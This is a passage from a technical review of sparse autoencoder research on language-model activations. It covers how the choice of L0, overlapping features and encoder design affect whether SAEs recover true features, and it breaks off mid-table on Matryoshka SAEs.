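Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest test has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another SAE at the ground-truth solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another's features. When feature 0 was negatively correlated with the others, the component was negative.

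At an L0 of 1.8, the SAE has to leave out only one in ten active features. The mixing got worse as L0 fell to 1.7, and below that the latents hardly resembled the features. The mixing also increased with the strength of the correlation, whether positive or negative, and disappeared at zero correlation. A test with only independent features would have missed this failure, because the SAE's directions would have looked perfect and only its recall would have been a little low.

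### Why training leaves the correct solution

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that squared error favours mixing when L0 is too low. Suppose feature 1 fires alone on 40% of inputs, features 1 and 2 fire together on another 40%, and only one latent may be active at a time. With strengths of 1, the true directions leave an average squared error of 0.40, because feature 2 is always lost. If the latent for feature 1 points along $0.6 f_1 + 0.4 f_2$ instead, the error falls to 0.154. (Feature 2 never fires alone here, so absorption would leave no error at all.)

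A second theorem covers any number of orthogonal features and shows that the true directions aren't even a local minimum. Tilt latent $i$ slightly, from $f_i$ to $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$. On some inputs, latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but feature $j$'s own latent misses the cut. Call this event $A$. The reconstruction then lacks feature $j$, and the tilted latent supplies a little of it, which lowers the squared error by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. As with hedging, the error that the tilt adds on other inputs grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so the loss $\mathcal{L}$ starts to fall at once:

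$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A].$$

Event $A$ occurs for some pair of features whenever an input has more active features than the SAE is allowed to use. Gradient descent then moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there.

The theorem doesn't fully match the experiment. Because strengths are never negative, the formula favours a positive component for any two features that sometimes fire together. It therefore predicts positive mixing between independent features, where the experiment found none, and between anti-correlated features, where the experiment found negative mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the direction reverses for anti-correlated features, but their proof doesn't show this.

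The mismatch probably arises because the trained SAEs have a decoder bias, which the theorem omits. BatchTopK applies almost the same cutoff to every input, so whether it drops a feature depends mainly on that feature's own strength. In the five-feature test with an L0 of 1.8, it drops each feature on about 4% of inputs. The bias can make up for the average loss, which keeps independent features from mixing, as it did in the single-latent hedging test. But when the firings have a correlation of 0.4, feature $j$ is dropped on 6.4% of the inputs where feature $i$ is present, so a positive component of feature $j$ in latent $i$ helps. With a correlation of −0.4, it is dropped on only 1.6% of those inputs, and a negative component helps.

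This argument wouldn't apply to a plain TopK SAE, which is more likely to drop a feature when many others are active, so independent features might mix.

Negative mixing may be weaker in language models than in the toy test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that a latent for French poetry could contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter", since the two rarely occur together. But a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 contributes almost nothing to the decoder bias, so there is almost nothing to subtract when another feature fires. Each such component should therefore be tiny, although a latent could contain many of them.

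### Too many active latents

When a BatchTopK SAE's L0 is above the true value, sets of wrong directions can also reconstruct the inputs exactly, and the higher the L0, the more such sets there are. Reconstruction error alone therefore can't single out the true features, and the SAE has no L1 penalty to do so.

The same team's post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* compares SAEs with different L0s on 20 orthogonal features, where feature 0 is positively correlated with the rest. The true L0 is about 5, and an SAE with that L0 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 4, feature 0 no longer had its own latent and leaked into all the other latents. At 6, a few latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but neither SAE showed the systematic leak of feature 0. The team also lowered L0 gradually from 10 to 2 during one training run. The latents for rare features were the most distorted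 while L0 was too high, and the latents for common features broke first once L0 was too low.

An SAE's starting L0 can affect which features it learns, even if its final L0 is correct. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on a model with a true L0 of 11. One started at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2, and each SAE's L0 moved steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps, then stayed there for 5,000 more. The SAE that started too high learned the correct features, while the one that started too low still had many wrong latents at the end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think these latents, which mix features, are a local minimum. But the second SAE might still have recovered slowly with more training, because it spent only the last sixth of its training at an L0 that allowed the correct solution to reconstruct well.

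The post also tested training with two reconstruction losses at once, one computed with 4 active latents and the other with 8. With equal weights, feature 0 had its own latent again but still leaked into other latents. When the loss with 8 latents counted 20 times as much, the SAE recovered all the features, even though neither L0 works alone. This method still requires choosing one L0 below the true value and one above it, as well as the weight.

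### Plots of sparsity against reconstruction

Papers on new SAE designs typically plot reconstruction error against L0, with one curve per design. Readers take the design with the lowest curve as the best. *Sparse but Wrong* tests this practice on a larger model with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, random positive and negative correlations, and a true L0 of 11.

With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. With an L0 of 18, it learned many features correctly and mixed others. With an L0 of 5, it mixed features in every latent, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. This last SAE is the one compared earlier with the ground-truth SAE, and its squared error was 2.73 against 4.88 for the ground-truth SAE.

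The second number comes from the features that are left out. With 11 features active and only five latents allowed, BatchTopK leaves out about six features. Each has a strength of about 1, and the weakest are left out first, so the total error is slightly less than 5. The trained SAE has the same number of active latents, but each one also carries parts of features that tend to occur together, which removes 44% of the error.

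(The published firing rates don't quite add up to the stated true L0s. They give about 9.9 for this model and 6.3 for the one with 20 features. The stated value of 11 is probably right, since an error of 4.88 fits six missing features much better than five.)

A plot of these results would place the ground-truth SAE above the trained one at every L0 below 11. A training method that found the true features perfectly would therefore look worse on this plot than the trained SAE. The gap exists even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents have "virtually no relation" to the features, according to the post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*.

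The objection is weaker at higher L0. When L0 is comfortably above the true L0, the ground-truth SAE has no error, so no other SAE can beat it. The plot then has a milder problem, which is that it doesn't separate the true features from wrong ones that also reconstruct well. To know which problem affects a published comparison, we would need the true L0 of a language model.

### Finding the right L0 from the decoder

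Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a score that doesn't require the true features. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their decoder directions should overlap. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity, $c_{\text{dec}}$, is the average overlap between all pairs of the $L$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{i<j} |w_i \cdot w_j|,$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, scaled to length 1. Suppose a shared feature $g$ leaks into every latent, so that $w_i = \sqrt{1 - \gamma_i^2}\, f_i + \gamma_i g$. If all these features are orthogonal, the overlap between latents $i$ and $j$ is $\gamma_i \gamma_j$. A leak of 0.3 in every latent gives a score of 0.09, while the true features score zero. The absolute value stops positive and negative leaks from cancelling out in the average.

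In the 50-feature model, with five training runs at each setting, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. An SAE with only 25 latents should learn the 25 most common features, whose true L0 is 7.6. The score for that SAE was lowest at 7.6, although the narrow width still caused some hedging. The correct L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as on the data.

JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve. Their L0 tended to stay near 11 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients, so they may be less sensitive to a poorly chosen coefficient.

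A low score doesn't prove that the features are right. The diagonals between two true features are perpendicular to each other, so an SAE that learned them would score zero. The score is therefore useful for comparing SAEs that differ only in L0, assuming their mistakes are shared leaks.

### Gemma and Llama

For the test on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with performance on more than 100 probing tasks.

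On Llama, the score had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On Gemma, it was high at very low L0s, fell sharply, and then stayed nearly flat over a long range that included its lowest point. In both models, the curve bent at an L0 of about 200, and probing performance peaked near there. Results on layer 12 of Gemma were similar. The score there was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

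The L0 that matches peak probing performance is at the bend, or "elbow", of the score curve, which is not always where the score is lowest. This weakens the result, because the toy experiments support using the minimum, and people can disagree about where a curve bends. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the score is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one. They also tried using the score to adjust L0 automatically during training, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

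The location of the probing peak is uncertain too. In the later audit of SAE metrics, Chanin found that repeating this probing test on the same SAE gives nearly the same result. But when the classifier could use 16 latents, the best of four similar SAE variants was different for each of three training seeds. The poor results at very low L0s are more convincing than the exact position of the peak.

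Probing performance could also peak at some L0 for a reason unrelated to mixing. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision, so the best L0 for a classifier balances the two. The benchmark combines overlapping features, hierarchy and narrow SAEs. Under those conditions, no L0 gave near-perfect recovery, and the highest average F1 score was about 0.88.

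A single L0 may not be correct for every latent in an SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly inputs to layer 12 of Gemma project onto the latents' decoder directions. If a latent contains pieces of many features, unrelated inputs should have sizeable positive and negative projections onto it. At an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests cleaner latents, but a separate group of large positive projections also appeared. They suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, did much better on probing at high L0s than BatchTopK SAEs.

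### If the true features overlap

The proof behind $c_{\text{dec}}$ assumes orthogonal features, but the features of a language model can't all be orthogonal if there are more of them than dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that random overlaps are small and that systematic mixing usually outweighs them. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. A feature mixed into every latent would need a component of about 0.13 in each to produce the same overlap, so mild mixing could be hard to detect. Still, random overlap adds roughly the same amount at every L0, so it shouldn't much change the L0 at which $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest.

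Overlap that reflects meaning is a bigger problem. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Under tight compression, or with a penalty on large weights, the network gave overlapping directions to words that occur together. The direction for "December" pointed partly towards the direction for "Christmas", so each helped to reconstruct the other. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, from a fairly small set of features with human ratings, that language models also align related features instead of keeping them nearly orthogonal.

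If that is right, a perfect SAE would have high similarity between some of its latents. Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" are 60 degrees apart. The correct latents would have a similarity of 0.5. A worse SAE that learned "December" and only the part of "Christmas" perpendicular to it would get a lower score, zero, on that pair.

It is less clear whether this would mislead someone choosing an L0. The score averages over more than 500 million pairs of latents in these SAEs, and related concepts may make up a small share of them. Genuine overlap would also have to change with L0 to move the score's minimum, which could happen if SAEs with different L0s learned different kinds of features, such as broad topics at one L0 and closely related details at another. The agreement with probing is some evidence against a large error, but only for the few layers tested.

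### Are most SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. They found that most of the public SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, had an L0 below 100. They estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250.

That estimate comes from one layer and one width, while the public SAEs cover many models, layers and widths. Narrower SAEs should have a lower correct L0, so some of the public ones may be closer to their correct L0 than the comparison suggests. There is fairly strong evidence that an L0 in the tens is too low for SAEs like the ones trained on Gemma and Llama in these experiments, but the claim about most SAEs is an extrapolation.

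Low L0s remain common in newer releases. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs that cover every layer have target L0s of 10 and 100, and a more detailed set for four layers of each model has targets of 10, 50 and 150. The Gemma 2 results don't show whether 150 is too low for these models, but 10 would be extremely low if the true values are similar.

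Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that low L0s help explain disappointing results from steering, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its output. A mixed latent would push the model towards several concepts at once, perhaps in a combination that never occurs in text. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives some evidence against this as the main explanation. It reports much better steering after a change in how the latents are labelled, and signs that SAEs with either low or high sparsity can work. Poor labels may therefore explain much of the earlier disappointment, even if some latents were also mixed.

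## What changes when the features overlap

Researchers tested SAEs on overlapping features before they began using orthogonal ones to isolate causes. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, so the features had to overlap. About five features fired on each input, some more often than others, with strengths between 0 and 1. They thought an L1 SAE might reconstruct the data well without finding the features. To their slight surprise, the SAE recovered the features with L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. With a weaker penalty, it could still reconstruct the data well but recover the features poorly.

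SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as features did almost as well. The Conjecture team scored recovery with the mean max cosine similarity, which doesn't penalize surplus latents, so this result is consistent with the later test in which spare latents learned a duplicate and a combination. Their L1 coefficients aren't comparable with later ones because their code divided the penalty by the number of latents, a choice Sharkey later called "pretty silly".

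When the team trained SAEs on a small language model, the results differed considerably from those on the artificial data. They suggested that too little superposition in the artificial data might be one reason. Commenters agreed that two features per dimension was too easy. One group argued that the features would mostly form opposite pairs, with little strong interference, but then noted that random directions don't form such pairs. Sharkey accepted the broader point that the data was too easy and thought this probably explained much of the difference in results.

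In *Minor sparse coding update* (early 2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge raised the ratio of features to dimensions to eight, with 512 features in 64 dimensions. The artificial and language-model results looked much more alike than before. But they had also changed the firing rates and switched to a far smaller language model, so the extra overlap may not explain the closer match. Sharkey later suspected that the first language-model SAEs hadn't trained for long enough.

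### How much interference to expect

Suppose $k$ features of strength 1 are active and all feature directions are random. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$. If you read an inactive feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation, the result is the sum of $k$ such errors. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and the typical size of the sum is

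$$\sqrt{k} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}.$$

Interference therefore grows with the square root of the number of active features and shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions. With five active features, the typical error is 0.14 in 256 dimensions and 0.28 in 64.

The total number of features, $M$, also matters, because every inactive feature is another chance for a large error. The largest of $M$ random errors is about $\sqrt{2 \ln M}$ times the typical one. Keeping it below 0.5, half the strength of a real feature, takes roughly

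$$d > 8k \ln M$$

dimensions. For five active features out of 512, that is 250, so Conjecture's 256 dimensions were just enough for a simple readout to work on most inputs. (Features much weaker than 1 would still be hard to detect.)

The guarantee from Garg and colleagues needs a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2$ instead of $k$ because it covers every possible set of active features, including those for which all the errors have the same sign. On typical inputs, the errors partly cancel, so fewer dimensions are enough.

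### Repeating the small experiments

Several of the failures found with orthogonal features also appear when the features overlap slightly. If there are more features than dimensions, their average squared cosine similarity can't be lower than

$$\frac{M - d}{d(M-1)},$$

a limit known as the Welch bound. The table gives the square root of this limit as the smallest possible typical overlap.

| Orthogonal experiment | Overlapping repeat | Smallest typical overlap | Other changes | Result |
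|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption, 4 features in 50 dimensions | 10 in 9 | 0.11 | L1 coefficient raised from 0.00003 to 0.03 | Absorption persists |
| Five latents for 20 features in 50 dimensions | 20 in 19 | 0.05 | L1 coefficient raised to 0.01 | Parent and children still mix |
| Decoder similarity and L0, 50 features in 100 dimensions | 50 in 40 | 0.07 | None reported | Score still lowest near the true L0 |

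*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that, in the first repeat, the encoder row for the parent's latent responded unusually weakly to the eight unrelated features. Absorption may have made this easier. Ten directions in nine dimensions satisfy one linear relation, so no encoder row can respond to only one feature. But if the parent and child directions overlap negatively, a row that responds to the parent with $+1$ and the child with $-1$, the pattern that causes absorption, can have exactly zero response to the other eight.

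The tied SAE that avoided absorption in this test no longer had zero reconstruction error, because each of its latents also responded slightly to every other active feature.

The second repeat uses a harder hierarchy than the one described earlier. Feature 6 fires whenever feature 5 or feature 7 does, and all three are among the five features that the SAE would represent if the features were independent. With orthogonal directions, the SAE used two latents for mixtures of the three, which freed a latent for feature 3. With overlapping directions, features 3, 4 and 8 had clear latents, while features 5, 6 and 7 were still mixed. *Broken Latents* calls the result "a noisier version" of the orthogonal one.

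Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also repeated their five-feature test of low L0 with small overlaps between the features. The mixing again followed the sign of the correlation. To see this clearly, they subtracted the features' own overlaps from the heat maps. An L0 of 1.8 had given a readable pattern with orthogonal features, but it now damaged the SAE too much, so they had to use 1.9. Overlap therefore seems to leave less room for error in choosing L0.

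The proof behind the decoder similarity score assumes orthogonal features, so the 50-feature repeat with overlapping features is a useful test. Across five training runs, the score was still roughly lowest at the true L0, even though interference was fairly strong. With about 11 features active, the typical error in a reading is at least 0.24, although any two features may overlap only slightly.

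*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes its ten features in nine dimensions as more crowded than the features in a real language model. A typical pair of its features probably does overlap more than a typical pair in a language model. But on average fewer than one feature is active at a time in that test, so the typical error is only about 0.09. A language model with hundreds of active features could have more interference even with smaller overlaps.

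Since most of these repeats also changed the L1 coefficient or L0, they don't show how much harm overlap does on its own.

### Thousands of features in a hundred dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues ran a much harder test, with 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, about 20 at a time, with strengths mostly close to 1. Each SAE had the correct width (3,200 latents) and the correct target L0 (20).

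In the simpler version, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. Here the BatchTopK SAE mentioned earlier explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

The TopK result shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the features, so the other SAEs failed because of their design or training. Korznikov and colleagues plausibly suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents for every input leaves less room for wrong solutions. TopK's success can't come from using the right number of latents on each input, because the number of active features varies by about four either side of 20 and TopK, unlike BatchTopK, can't adapt to that.

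The gap also makes it risky to generalise from one design to the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expected their BatchTopK results on L0 to apply to TopK SAEs because the two designs are so similar. In this test, the two designs gave nearly opposite results at the same width and L0.

Explaining 67% of the variance is not very impressive, because even random directions unrelated to the features can reconstruct an activation fairly well. We can divide 3,200 new random directions into 20 groups of 160. From each group in turn, we pick the direction closest to the unexplained part of the activation, then subtract the part that lies along it. Each pick removes about 7% of the remaining squared length, so 20 picks remove more than three quarters of the original squared length. This works because there are so many directions to choose from in so few dimensions.

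In the second version, firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000, to imitate the many rare features that researchers expect in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

In those percentages, a very rare feature counts as much as a very common one. If the recovered features were the most common ones, TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99% of all feature firings, and the other designs' 7–9% would account for 50–59%. These SAEs therefore captured a much larger share of the feature activity than of the features, but a researcher looking for a rare concept would still probably not find it. Rarity lowers the scores as well as overlap, since a feature that fires once in 100,000 inputs gives the SAE little to learn from.

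The equal-rate version is better evidence about overlap. Its features fired independently, so no hierarchy or correlation could cause absorption or hedging, and the SAEs had the right width and L0. Independence therefore isn't enough for reliable recovery, and the successes with orthogonal features also depended on orthogonality. Scale may also have contributed, because the orthogonal tests described earlier used at most 50 features. Running the same test with 3,200 orthogonal features in 3,200 dimensions would separate the effects of overlap and scale.

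Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have about 32 latents per dimension. Nobody knows whether language models have that many features per dimension. The interference formula shows that this ratio isn't the main source of difficulty. The table assumes random directions and strengths of 1.

| Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Typical error | Inactive features that read above 0.5, per input |
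|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 420 |
| 73,728 | 2,304 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| 73,728 | 2,304 | 200 | 0.29 | 3,300 |

The first row is Conjecture's original test and the second is the 3,200-feature test. The last two rows keep 32 features per dimension but use the number of dimensions in Gemma-2-2B. With 20 active features, false readings almost disappear. With 200, near the L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for that model, there are thousands per input. Real features vary in strength and don't point in random directions, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but the number of features active at once seems to matter more than the number of features per dimension.

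### What theory guarantees

The theorems about complete dictionaries described earlier don't apply when there are more features than dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies that case for a tied SAE with no biases or L1 penalty. It concludes that full recovery isn't assured unless the features are extremely sparse, meaning that almost every input with any active feature has only one.

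Their reasoning is easiest to see when two features point in opposite directions. Suppose feature 1 is orthogonal to features 2 and 3, which are opposites, and the three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The opposites mostly cancel, so the SAE's latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2, the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 appears inactive. These errors occur even though the SAE has the true directions and no reconstruction error. If only one feature is active, nothing cancels and its latent is correct.

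In this example, the activation contains only the difference between features 2 and 3, so no method, including an SAE, could recover their separate strengths.

The positive result is also limited, because it assumes that no two features overlap positively. This condition is based on the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in small networks. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy it, so the theorem covers far fewer features per dimension than the 3,200-feature test had. Random directions would almost certainly violate the condition too, because about half of their overlaps are positive.

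Cui and colleagues also state that, with one latent per feature and extreme sparsity, the true directions are the only solution. That can't hold in general for an SAE with a plain ReLU and no sparsity penalty. If four features lie along the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes, four latents along the halves of two rotated axes can reconstruct every activation exactly, because each opposite pair supplies the positive and negative parts of one coordinate. Reconstruction error is therefore the same for the true axes and the rotated ones, as it was with orthogonal features. A TopK limit of one active latent would rule out the rotated solution, which usually needs two.

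### What a one-step encoder can't do

Another example from Cui and colleagues uses three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of the three features cancel, so subtracting 0.3 from each strength gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0 without changing the activation. No method could recover the original strengths from this activation, but one that looks for the sparsest description could find the second set, which has only two active features.

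The SAE in the example doesn't find it. The dot products with the three directions are

$$r = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.3),$$

so after the ReLU the latents read 0.3, 0 and 0. The second feature is missing and the first is too weak.

The raw readings still contain the answer. If at most two features are active, subtracting the smallest reading from each one and dividing by 1.5 gives the correct strengths:

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \min_j r_j}{1.5}, \qquad z = (0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0).$$

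A ReLU encoder can't do this calculation with one latent per feature, because it computes each latent without using the others' readings. Choosing different encoder rows doesn't help, because the three feature directions add up to zero. If a latent's response to feature 1 is $+1$, its responses to features 2 and 3 must add up to $-1$, so they can't both be zero.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by O'Neill and colleagues, proves a general version of this limit. An encoder that applies one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity can't always find the best sparse description, even when that description is recoverable according to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap. "Amortised" means that the SAE learns one fast function for all inputs instead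 of searching for the best description of each. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal description of every activation.

The theorem shows that there is a gap but doesn't give its size on a particular dataset. The gap should be small when interference is weak. In the third row of the table above, a dot product and a threshold would identify nearly all the active features, provided their strengths are close to 1. In the second row, the same readout would make many mistakes.

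An SAE can also have an amortisation gap and still learn the right decoder directions. The TopK SAE recovered almost all of the 3,200 features with a one-step encoder, but recovery scores measure only the decoder. If an SAE used the true directions as its encoder rows and kept the 20 largest readings on each input, then by the same approximation only about 7 of those 20 latents would correspond to features that were present. The trained encoder may do somewhat better, but a recovery rate of 99.9% doesn't show that it identifies the right features on each input. A slower search over the same decoder directions, such as the one Matching Pursuit SAEs use, might identify more of the features present.

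With orthogonal features, the ground-truth SAE computes every feature's strength exactly in one step, so this gap can be zero. A test on orthogonal features therefore can't measure how well an encoder handles interference.

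## Using the tests to compare architectures

Researchers who propose a new SAE design often test it on artificial features first. The design may do well because it is good at finding features, or because it favours an arrangement that the experimenter happened to build into the data. The second explanation is easy to miss when the features are orthogonal, since several designs push their latents towards being orthogonal to each other.

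### Tied SAEs

A tied SAE reads and writes along the same directions, so $W_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$. In the small tests it also has no encoder bias. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* suggested tying the weights as a remedy for absorption, in which the parent's latent writes along $f_0$ but reads along $f_0 - f_1$. The tied SAE recovered all four orthogonal features, including the parent and the child.

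To see why, suppose a tied SAE had the absorbed decoder directions, $f_0$ for the parent's latent and $f_0 + f_1$ (scaled to length 1) for the child's. When the parent fires alone, the child's latent fires too, because its direction overlaps with $f_0$. The SAE then reconstructs $1.5 f_0 + 0.5 f_1$, for a squared error of 0.5. When both features fire, it reconstructs $2 f_0 + f_1$, for an error of 1. At the test's firing rates the average error is 0.15, and with an L1 coefficient of 0.00003, any saving in the sparsity penalty is too small to offset it.

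If two latents in a tied SAE have a positive cosine similarity $c$, an input along one also activates the other with strength $c$. The reconstruction then includes their overlap twice, which adds $c^2$ to the squared error. An untied SAE can adjust its encoder to cancel the overlap, but a tied one has to make the latents perpendicular.

When the features are orthogonal, this preference rules out most wrong answers, but it doesn't rule out the diagonals $f_0 + f_1$ and $f_0 - f_1$, which are also perpendicular. A tied SAE can reconstruct every input in the hierarchy exactly with them, so the choice depends on the L1 penalty. At the test's firing rates, the penalty averages 0.30 for the true features and 0.35 for the diagonals. If the child were present on more than 41% of the parent's appearances, instead of 20%, the diagonals would have the lower L1 (ignoring biases). The true features would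 still be a local minimum, so training might find them anyway, but the success of tying in this test is partly due to how rare the child was.

Tied SAEs also passed the test with spare latents described earlier, and a version of it in which one parent had two children. A combination latent reduces L1 only if the separate latents turn off when both features are present, and a tied encoder can't turn them off in that case.

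They failed when there were too few latents. In the earlier test where the latents for features 5 and 7 picked up part of feature 12, each also contained a small negative part of the other's feature. If the two latents are $f_5 + a f_{12} - b f_7$ and $f_7 + a f_{12} - b f_5$, their dot product is $a^2 - 2b$, which is zero when $b = a^2/2$. The mixed latents were perpendicular, so perpendicularity isn't evidence that latents are correct.

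The same team trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and still found problems that looked like absorption. A shortage of latents is a plausible cause. In the small tests, a mixed latent fired weakly when only part of its mixture was present, so histograms of its activations had several peaks. To repair the tied SAE, the team added a penalty that discouraged each latent from aligning with inputs that activated it only weakly. This gave clean latents in the small tests, but in one of them the SAE no longer represented the feature whose omission increased the loss most. The team couldn't get the method to work well on language models, where they suspect that the peaks overlap.

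Early SAEs for language models were often tied, but tying became less common after Bricken and colleagues untied theirs. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an argument for untying. In its SAEs, the more similar a latent's decoder direction was to another latent's, the more it differed from the latent's own encoder direction, which is expected if the encoder is cancelling interference. But absorption also makes the encoder and decoder differ, as a commenter on the absorption post pointed out, so the difference alone doesn't show that untying helps. The commenter asked for an example in which an untied SAE finds the correct features and a tied one doesn't.

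The earlier pair of "cat" and "happy", 60 degrees apart in a plane, is such an example. An untied SAE can use the true directions and reconstruct both features exactly. In a tied SAE without biases, the true directions give an error of 0.25 and an L1 of 1.5 whenever one feature fires alone. If it uses $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ instead, the error is zero and the L1 averages 1.18. Training therefore favors a tied SAE whose second latent is 30 degrees away from "happy" and whose "cat" latent fires at half strength whenever "happy" does. A test on orthogonal features can't detect this problem. Another commenter on the post made the similar point that toy models often have too much symmetry for untied weights to be useful.

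### Penalising similar latents

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) keep the encoder and decoder separate and penalize high cosine similarity between latents. Till had suggested a similar penalty against combination latents. On language models, *OrtSAE* (published at ICLR 2026) reports 65% less absorption than traditional SAEs, 15% less merging of independent features, and 9% more distinct features.

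Four orthogonal features would be an even easier test for this design than for a tied SAE. The true features have zero similarity to one another, so the penalty is zero at the correct solution. An absorbing latent has a similarity of 0.71 with the parent's latent, and a combination latent has the same similarity with each of its parts, so the penalty discourages both. Absorption lowered the L1 term by only 0.029 in the four-feature test, before multiplying by a coefficient of 0.00003, so a very weak similarity penalty would outweigh that reduction.

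The test also makes absorption unusually easy to detect, because the parent and child are equally strong. If the child is five times as strong as the parent, the merged direction has a similarity of only 0.20 with the parent. The "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B, which fired about five times as strongly as the latent for words starting with S, may be closer to this unequal case. The 65% reduction on language models is therefore better evidence for the design than success on four equally strong features would be.

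The drawback of the similarity penalty appears only when the true features overlap. In the "cat" and "happy" example, now with an untied SAE, moving the second latent from "happy" to the perpendicular direction $(0, 1)$ leaves the reconstruction exact but raises the L1 by 0.37 each time "happy" fires alone. The move reduces the similarity penalty by the same amount however often "happy" fires alone. Representing a rarer feature wrongly therefore raises the average L1 less, so a uniform penalty should distort rare features first.

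*C2R* (2026), which proposes a competing method, makes the related objection that a uniform penalty like the one in *OrtSAE* can destroy rare features early in training. Its method weights the correction by the similarity between two latents, which concentrates it on redundant pairs, and scales it with how strongly the latents fire. Tests on orthogonal features can't compare the two approaches on this point, because the features have no genuine similarity for either method to preserve.

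Someone may also want perpendicular latents for practical reasons. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) adds the squared dot products between latents to the loss of a TopK SAE, aiming to change one feature in a language model without disturbing others. The model's own features don't need to be nearly orthogonal for this purpose, but they do if someone treats the resulting latents as the model's features.

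### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, train several SAEs inside one another. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the losses at these levels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \dots, L\}} \big(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\big) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

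where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. In the BatchTopK version $S_m$ is zero.

The design encourages the early latents to represent common, general features, and it penalizes absorption. Suppose the parent's latent is in the inner level and the child's is outside it. If the parent's latent turns off when the child appears, the inner level reconstructs nothing on that input and has a squared error of 2, compared with 1 if the latent stays on.

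But the inner level is also a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off with four orthogonal features: a parent that fires on 25% of inputs and three children that each fire on 15% of the inputs where the parent fires. They gave the inner level a single latent and multiplied that level's loss by a coefficient $\beta$. They started each SAE at the correct solution to see where training would move it.

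| Weight on the inner level | Children in the parent latent's encoder | Failure |
|---|---|---|
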